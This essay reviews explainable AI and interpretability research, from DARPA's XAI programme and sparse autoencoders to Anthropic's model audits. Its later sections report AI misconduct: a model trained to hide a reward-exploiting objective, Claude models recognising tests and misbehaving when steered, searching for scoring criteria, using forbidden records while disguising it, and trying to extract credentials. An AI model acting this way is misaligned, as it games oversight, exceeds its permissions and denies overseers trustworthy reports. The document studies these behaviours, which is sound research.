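Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on machine learning systems that give people reasons for their outputs. It grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, as banks, courts and hospitals began to use models that nobody could easily explain. Its promise, close to the one Amodei made later, was that people who could see why a model had reached a decision would know when to trust it and could correct it when it was wrong. XAI researchers had no threshold like the one in fusion, but they could show explanations to people and count how many of the model's errors those people caught. Few researchers did this, and the results were mostly disappointing.

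### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that US officials later wanted to run an interpretability programme, began a four-year explainable AI (XAI) programme in May 2017. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), its manager, David Gunning, promised users answers to questions including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The formal goal, as stated in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A user might be an intelligence analyst deciding whether to act on an AI system's recommendation. Gunning told TechTalks that the programme had chosen to focus on lay users rather than machine learning experts (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019).

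Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some of the work resembled today's interpretability research. For example, a team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts, so that its system could explain the label "bicycle" by identifying two wheels and handlebars. Other teams used simpler models, or treated a model as a black box and fitted an approximation to its behaviour.

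DARPA took evaluation seriously. Gunning and Aha wrote that nobody could measure the value of an explanation without experiments on people, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as independent evaluator. Users would do a task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or an ordinary system that couldn't explain itself. The researchers would then measure satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. But the teams chose their own test problems in the first phase and ran their own experiments. DARPA's framework listed correcting the system's errors, which was half of the promise, as "extra credit". Gunning and Aha also didn't say how much better users had to perform for the programme to count as a success.

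By July 2021 Matt Turek was managing the programme, and he listed its lessons in slides titled *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is when users most need help. His slides give no figures for these effects, and the evaluation report they cite dates from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

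The results that come with figures don't show that explanations improved users' decisions. One technique raised a model's accuracy at identifying aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%, which is useful but doesn't involve a user. In another study, radiologists who saw explanations could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had learned something about the algorithm, but the study doesn't show that they became better at diagnosis.

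### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Some of DARPA's teams used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each part of the input changes. Suppose a model scores a photograph for "bird". If brightening one beak pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2. If the same change to a sky pixel raises the score by only 0.0001, its gradient is 0.01. The map shows the beak pixel as bright and the sky pixel as dark. Other methods adjust the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

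The cleaner maps looked convincing, often because they traced the outline of the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on what the model had learned. They replaced a trained image model's weights (the internal numbers set by training) with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the model learned should change a great deal. The plain gradient maps did, as did those from a method called GradCAM, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed.

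In a second test, the team trained models on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". The models could only memorise the labels, and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The team pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures. Someone trying to work out why a model misclassifies scans would learn nothing about the model from such a map, even if the map looked sensible.

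Defenders of the maps replied that the test was flawed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets an excellent score on it, because noise never resembles the original map. They also covered parts of images to see which ones affected the model's answer, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this second test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depended on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the original test.

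Binder and colleagues are right that passing the test doesn't make a map good, and that we shouldn't rank methods by their scores. Their defence of methods that fail is less complete. They argue that randomising only the later layers leaves much of the network's processing intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. But Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the whole network. A map that traces the outline of a bird would also do fairly well when researchers cover up parts of the picture, because the bird is usually the part that matters.

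### Apartments and beer reviews

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people can do something with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the model's formula. In its simplest version, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This explanation was certain to be faithful because the formula was the model itself.

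People who saw the simple formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

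The same thing happened when the team repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American ones. It didn't happen in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the effect returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The team attributes this to the formula giving people too much to look at, so that they overlooked the bathrooms. If so, a short warning helped them more than seeing the whole formula did.

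Other studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, and leaving the decision to the AI would have raised it further.

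Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. One task was to decide whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence beat both, at 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, their accuracy was 88%, not significantly different. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by an expert did no better.

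This appears to contradict Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but both could be true in different settings. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5%, possibly because most of those errors were obvious to a human reader. Explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong about beer reviews or law school admission questions, and an analyst facing a mistake that is hard to see is probably closer to that situation.

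### Explanations that persuade

If explanations make people accept wrong answers, someone could use them to deceive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had prompted GPT-3 to write both honest and deceptive explanations, for example by having it complete "This is false because..." for a true headline. The deceptive explanations were more convincing than the honest ones. Both kinds were arguments about the news rather than accounts of what the model had computed, so the experiment measured persuasion and did not test interpretability tools. But users get the same kind of text when they ask a chatbot to explain itself.

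People's sense that they understand an AI is also a poor guide to whether they do. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied people making decisions with an AI whose explanations they could explore, in some versions through conversation. Their trust and sense of understanding increased, which partly explained why they relied more on the AI when they shouldn't have. People who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions. DARPA was therefore right to measure understanding separately from satisfaction.

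### What researchers have found since

Most explainable AI researchers never tested whether their explanations helped people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7%, reported a human study. Its keyword search probably missed some, and a paper about a debugging tool may not need a study of ordinary users. But even if the true number were five times as high, about 96% of the papers would offer no evidence that the explanations helped anyone.

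*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles. People given an AI's answers with explanations did better than people with no help. But in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people given the answers alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

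Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer the most hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They argue that people in the usual experiment can't learn when an explanation suggests the AI is wrong, because they are never told the right answer. They re-analysed 74 studies and compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. People working with an AI did 0.30 standard deviations better than that benchmark when they got explanations and feedback on the right answers, and 0.31 worse when they got explanations without feedback.

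The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random. The 95% interval for the 0.30 estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Even if the combination beats either partner alone, that doesn't show that explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every review, and the combination did beat either partner alone, but it did just as well without the explanations.

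### From lay users to safety researchers

The main user of today's interpretability tools is a researcher who studies one language model for weeks. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, so being overwhelmed by a formula should be much less of a problem for the researcher. In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. Seeing the formula helped these experts find the error, even though it made lay users worse at correcting it.

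As part of DARPA's programme, a team at Carnegie Mellon University also built an early tool to help experts find "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Turek reported that a person using the tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020. The task resembles the exercise in which Anthropic's blue teams looked for planted faults, and the result may be the programme's most relevant to AI safety. But the comparison didn't include a person working without the tool, so we can't tell how much the tool helped.

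Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by explanations. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much. Researchers studying a language model may also lack the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important, because nobody can tell them whether the model has a hidden goal. They can get some of that feedback by testing their methods on models with deliberately planted faults.

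The problem Adebayo and colleagues found has carried over to interpretability research almost unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in them. They had run so many comparisons without correcting for chance that some were bound to show an effect. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, most likely because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them. Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods to random networks and also got plausible results.

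Running every method on a randomized copy of the network as well takes little extra work and removes some of these false findings. Altering a model's activations and observing the effect also helps, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that large networks often have several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so incompatible explanations can survive the experiment. Bansal's comparison with a plain confidence score also applies to interpretability research, and researchers later compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in a similar way.

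But researchers rarely make the final decision about a model. The executives who decide whether to release it may see only a short summary of the interpretability team's findings. They are then in much the same position as the people reading beer reviews, and a clear, plausible summary could make them more confident whether or not it is correct.

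## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2025

Interpretability researchers' biggest bet between 2023 and 2025 was sparse autoencoders, which they hoped would break a model's activations into features that people could read. For about a year the results looked very good. By July 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin where the method had disappointed. This case is useful to forecasters because it was short and well documented, and because an outside researcher published predictions about the most famous result two weeks before it appeared.

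### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers wanted a new tool because studying single neurons had worked poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and attributed this mix to superposition.

A network with two neurons can store three concepts. Suppose it stores legal language as the direction (1, 0), DNA sequences as (0, 1) and Hebrew as (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron then responds to both legal language and Hebrew, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. If a passage produces the activations (1.2, 1.6), it could be Hebrew at strength 2, or legal language at strength 1.2 mixed with DNA at strength 1.6. Hardly any text contains both legal language and DNA sequences, so Hebrew is the better guess. Concepts can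 share neurons in this way as long as few of them occur together. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

Building networks without superposition would be simpler, and Bricken and colleagues tried it by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still responded to mixtures of different kinds of text. To explain why, they give an example with a single neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own distinctive word. If the neuron fires for one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours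 the neuron that fires for two kinds. This is evidence against the hope that companies can easily choose more explainable designs, though it applies only to models trained in the usual way.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model contains the concepts but they overlap, researchers need a way to separate them after training. A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. The first calculates how active each feature is from the model's activations, setting any negative values to zero. The second multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few should be active at once.

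Researchers train the autoencoder to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x is the list of original activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the activity of feature i, and λ sets how heavily to penalise activity. (This version assumes that every direction has length 1.) The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes it costly to use many features.

For the passage that produced (1.2, 1.6), with λ set to 0.1, three possible answers compare as follows.

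| Active features | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal 1.2 and DNA 1.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Hebrew 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hebrew 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The penalty steers the autoencoder away from the mixture of law and DNA, as intended. But the third answer has the lowest loss, even though it slightly understates how strongly Hebrew is present. Researchers call this problem shrinkage, and it is a small early sign that minimizing the loss does not always give the most accurate answer.

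Researchers add labels such as "Hebrew" after training the autoencoder. They look at the passages that activate a feature most and work out what those passages have in common, often with help from another language model.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, published their result in October 2023. They took a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and broke its activations into 4,096 features. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active. Turning the feature up made the model produce Arabic characters, and no single neuron did the same job. As a control they also shuffled the model's weights at random. The autoencoder then found features for single words, and others that they couldn't make sense of. (When the argument over random networks flared up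 later, a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that this control dated from the first paper.)

This was good evidence that the method found something real in a very small model. Anthropic's announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, went further and described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". As a forecast, this meant that the method would work on commercial models once somebody paid to scale it up.

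*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) showed that sparse autoencoders could scale to Claude 3 Sonnet. The team used three, and the largest had about 34 million features. Some features were abstract, including one that responded to bugs in several programming languages but ignored spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team turned this feature up, Claude invented an error message for code that worked. When they turned it down, Claude predicted the output of broken code as if the bug weren't there.

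Other features seemed relevant to safety, including ones for deception, flattery and biological weapons. In one test the team asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the team turned that feature up, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things.

Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A model trained on millions of stories will have a feature for betrayal whether or not it is inclined to betray anyone. The team also reported that about 65% of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), which left about 12 million. The figure of over 30 million that Amodei later gave is therefore the size of the autoencoder rather than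 a count of working features. Twelve million is about 1% of his guess of a billion concepts.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The paper estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features, and that finding every feature would take far more computing power than training Claude did. This is a problem for detecting dangerous behaviour, because the most dangerous kinds may also be rare.

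Public claims about this research were less cautious. Chris Olah told the New York Times that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", though he added that many other challenges remained. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had gone much further, claiming in a policy document that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. That fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, but the firm invests in AI companies, so it also had an obvious reason to want policymakers to believe the claim.

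### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Claude paper came out, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. Casper is an interpretability researcher and a frequent critic of the field. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* records the wording of his predictions. The last column of the table below follows Casper's own scoring.

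| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Change behaviour by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its features and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that the autoencoder strips out unforeseen abilities | 20% | No |
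| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs from their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

These were excellent forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Casper's score is 0.022. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and one who knew that three of the ten would happen, but not which, would have scored 0.21 by saying 30% every time.

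The first three predictions were fairly safe, because other researchers had already done similar things. Casper's skill was in predicting that the paper would be full of striking illustrations but would include no comparison in which the autoencoder beat other methods.

Casper also graded the paper against his predictions in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, written the day the paper came out. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracted p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had assigned. The paper gained 0.26 points (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) for its successes and lost 1.00 for its failures, for a score of −0.74. He concluded that it had underperformed his expectations, and wondered whether "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety work did.

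That conclusion is stronger than the arithmetic supports. A score of −0.74 means Casper expected 3.74 of the ten predictions to come true, and three did. If we treat the predictions as independent, his own numbers imply a 33% chance that none of the last seven would come true, so the result should not have surprised him much. A paper can also leave out an experiment that would have worked. One commenter replied that it was worth first finding out whether the method scaled at all.

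Casper also complained, mostly fairly, that the paper didn't compare its edits with rival methods. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues did build simple probes from the same handful of examples, and these mostly failed to steer the model where features succeeded. But the team said it remained to be seen whether this advantage mattered in practice.

Traders on Manifold bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no". Eight was a high threshold, so the result is weak evidence of how many they did achieve.

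Later in 2024, Casper became more hopeful and gave a 60% chance that the next major paper from Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI would show sparse autoencoders competing with standard methods at finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. DeepMind's main results later suggested that sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

### How much of the model survives

One way to test an autoencoder is to replace the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. Bricken and colleagues reported that their features recovered 79% of the loss, meaning that the replacement raised the loss 21% as much as deleting the layer's output did.

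The measure makes autoencoders look better than they are because deleting activations can do enormous damage. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 when the reconstruction replaces the activations and to 13 when researchers delete them. The autoencoder has recovered 10 of the 11 points of loss that deletion adds, or 91%, but a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. One researcher guessed that by this standard GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably recover 90% of the loss of GPT-4.

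Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, suggested asking how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that performed as badly as the one with the autoencoder inserted. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million features, which left the model performing like one trained with about 10% of the compute. He guessed that most others fell between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures were for an autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several autoencoders, whose errors could add up.

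The conversion is rough because it relies on extrapolating how performance improves with compute. Bushnaq also found most papers' figures hard to convert. A smaller example points in the same direction. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives the small model's loss as 3.3. Replacing the last layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss to 3.57, even though the autoencoder captured about 93% of the variation in those activations.

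Some researchers replied that an autoencoder could be useful despite the damage. That seems right for diagnosis, because a blurred X-ray can still show a broken leg. But an autoencoder is less useful for assurance, because a fault might lie in the part it leaves out.

### Harmful requests and an ordinary probe

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published the most influential test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical job. They tried to detect harmful requests from users, including requests disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). The test also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for the word count of a dangerous-sounding text.

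The team trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to do well on the new jailbreaks because a few clean concepts should carry over, whereas an ordinary probe can use every activation and so might learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

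Instead, the ordinary probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new examples, on a scale where 1 means every harmful request gets a higher score than every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples properly. Detectors with about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

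The autoencoder also lost relevant information. An ordinary probe scored about 0.05 lower on the new examples when the team trained it on the reconstruction instead of the real activations.

Smith and colleagues couldn't say exactly why their expectation failed. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, which would be a lasting limit because even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't help much. Or the concept might be simple and their autoencoders had missed it, which might be fixable. They also admitted that the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because an autoencoder had exposed a flaw in the data, and fixing it helped the ordinary probe as well. This discovery turned out to be their best result. Early on, one of the most useful features for spotting harmless requests was a feature for question marks. The harmless examples included questions and the harmful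 ones were all instructions, so a detector could use punctuation as a shortcut.

One failed test wouldn't have changed the team's plans, but other groups had found similar problems when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had also found that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting deception. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in the method, and they made it a lower priority as part of a wider change of strategy.

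The broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), tested probes in conditions that might have favored autoencoders, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Ordinary probes did better on average in every condition. The lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had been optimistic at first and had titled an earlier post about the project "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They later changed the title and added a correction saying that their results were now substantially more negative. The early gains had disappeared once they compared autoencoders with stronger versions of the ordinary methods.

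This is a good reason to discount the first positive result for any interpretability tool. People who have just built a tool naturally spend more effort on getting it to work than on improving its rivals. The early claims about the osteoporosis gene took years to correct, but here the same researchers corrected themselves within months because each new comparison took little effort to run.

### A measure that improved without meaning much

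Researchers didn't run these tests until 2025, partly because they already had a metric that kept improving. Throughout 2024, several groups, including DeepMind's, designed autoencoders with lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features. They also built much larger ones. For one public release of more than 400 autoencoders, DeepMind used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

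The DeepMind team later judged this a serious tactical mistake. Zero error would have been very useful, but nobody expected to reach it, and nobody knew how much a smaller error would help. A team that cut its error by a fifth couldn't tell whether it had become any better at catching a deceptive model. The DeepMind team thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what they wanted, and much more once it tried practical tasks.

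Unlike the triple product in fusion, reconstruction error has no known threshold for success. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had looked for a satisfactory measure of success and not found one. Templeton and colleagues listed "Inability to Evaluate" among their limitations and called their loss only a proxy for interpretability. A forecaster who read the papers as well as the announcements could have found these warnings from the start.

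Scores for how readable the features are can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an autoencoder in which a small group of features copies the activations while a vast number of others each respond to one particular pair of words. The copied activations give a perfect reconstruction, and the average readability score is excellent because nearly all the features are easy to label, but researchers would have learned almost nothing about the model. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that activate often, which would expose this particular problem. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, report only weak consensus on which benchmarks to use.

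### Finding things nobody thought to look for

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need anyone to think of a concept first. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains the method's mixed record. It does badly when researchers already know what they want to detect or change, and well when they want to discover unknown concepts.

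Bricken and colleagues found a good example in their one-layer model, involving base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The autoencoder had one base64 feature when it had 512 features in total, and three when it had 4,096. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team worked out that it responded to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. It is unlikely that anyone would have trained a probe for that. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. DeepMind's question-mark feature was a similar discovery about a dataset.

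Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the results well, but they drew it after most of the results were in. Like other claims about autoencoders, it also needs to be tested against simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that researchers could uncover similar flaws in a dataset by training an ordinary probe and reading the passages that activated it most. A probe wouldn't help someone who didn't know what to train it on, so autoencoders probably keep some advantage in the most open-ended searches, where it is also hardest to tell what they have missed.

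Work on the method continues. agarriga argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that researchers should keep trying to get the method right, because finding a model's basic concepts is the only way to understand fully how it thinks. That argument depends on the superposition hypothesis being roughly correct, which some researchers disputed in 2026. Anthropic never gave up the method, and its May 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a study of how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour. By then the company was also using features to audit its own models, where auditors often don't know in advance what they will find.

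## Interpretability in model audits and incident investigations, 2025 and 2026

An audit is a search for dangerous tendencies in a model, usually before its developer releases it. Auditors mostly question the model and put it in staged situations, but since 2025 Anthropic's auditors have also examined its activations. In 2026 the company examined activations again after its models broke into other organisations' computers. These cases are closer than any benchmark to the use Amodei had in mind. Nearly all the successes have been in diagnosis.

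### The search for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the blue-team exercise that Amodei described, which was part diagnosis and part detection. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. The model first learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so.

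Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, conversation and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective. It is hard to tell how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success depended crucially on the training data. A team with the data but no interpretability tools would have been a better comparison.

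The sparse autoencoders may have helped mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. When AI agents later repeated the investigation, they succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same made-up documents as the model, and failed with one that was not trained on them.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Auditing an ordinary model is also difficult because the model may detect the audit. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself before a compliance check. The model took no misaligned action in any of them. But more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so the auditors wanted to know whether it would have behaved as well without recognizing the test.

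They compared snapshots of the model from different stages of training and picked out features that had become more active on such tests, including one for "fake or suspicious content". They added some features found by hand and some directions made by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". This gave them 14 directions. Steering against any of them made the model mention testing less often, and steering against some made it misbehave. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8–9%, and most rates were between 0% and 5%.

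The auditors also steered against ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions. Without this control, any steering of that strength might have explained the result. The 8–9% rate still needs caution because it is the highest of 14 attempts, and 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often, about 11% of the time, without any steering.

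The effect was weaker elsewhere. In 50 situations about sabotaging research, steering led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases. Steering led to none in a test about financial crimes, where the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and partly on real improvement.

This was diagnosis, since the auditors already knew from what the model said that it recognised tests. But it didn't always say so. In one situation it refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the auditors steered it away from the idea of testing, it deleted them, though the steering may also have damaged its reasoning. A perfect score was therefore less reassuring. Apollo Research, which tested the model separately, couldn't rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its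 evaluation awareness", according to Fortune (2025).

### Claude Mythos Preview and a feature that worked both ways

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was applying these methods on a much larger scale. While training Claude Mythos Preview, it tracked features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1%, used Claude to discard the uninteresting ones (such as a model reading a story about a liar), and had people read the most worrying. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring it. Anthropic fixed some training problems it found this way but never trained the model directly on the features, which Amodei had advised against.

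This counts as detection because nobody had complained about these episodes. However, the transcript clearly showed the model searching for the scoring criteria, so an ordinary monitor that read the text might have caught it too. The example therefore doesn't show how much the features added.

Interpretability tools added more in another case, where the model had been told not to look at certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task, and used it without saying so. Its written reasoning shows that it also widened its margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious, but doesn't show whether the broad search was an accident. It probably was, because no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, whereas features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared.

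The auditors also repeated the steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. Steering against test awareness made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than the previous Claude models did without steering. Mythos Preview's good behaviour may have depended less on recognising tests, or the three directions the auditors used may have captured only part of that recognition.

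The researchers also tried to explain a case of reckless behaviour. A user had asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials, so it tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active as it did so. When the researchers turned this feature down, the model stopped searching for credentials and attempted the task by ordinary means. Surprisingly, turning the feature up also reduced these searches, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other situations, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common, and only a larger one led to refusals.

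Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the dangerous action and the fact that it is wrong, so activating it weakly makes the model consider the action, while activating it strongly makes the model refuse. Unexpectedly, steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

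A feature's label is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when somebody changes the feature. This matters for the second half of Amodei's promise, in which developers repair the faults a scan finds. The auditors also struggled to use changes in the features to explain how training had produced the unwanted behaviors. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

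### Tools that put activations into words

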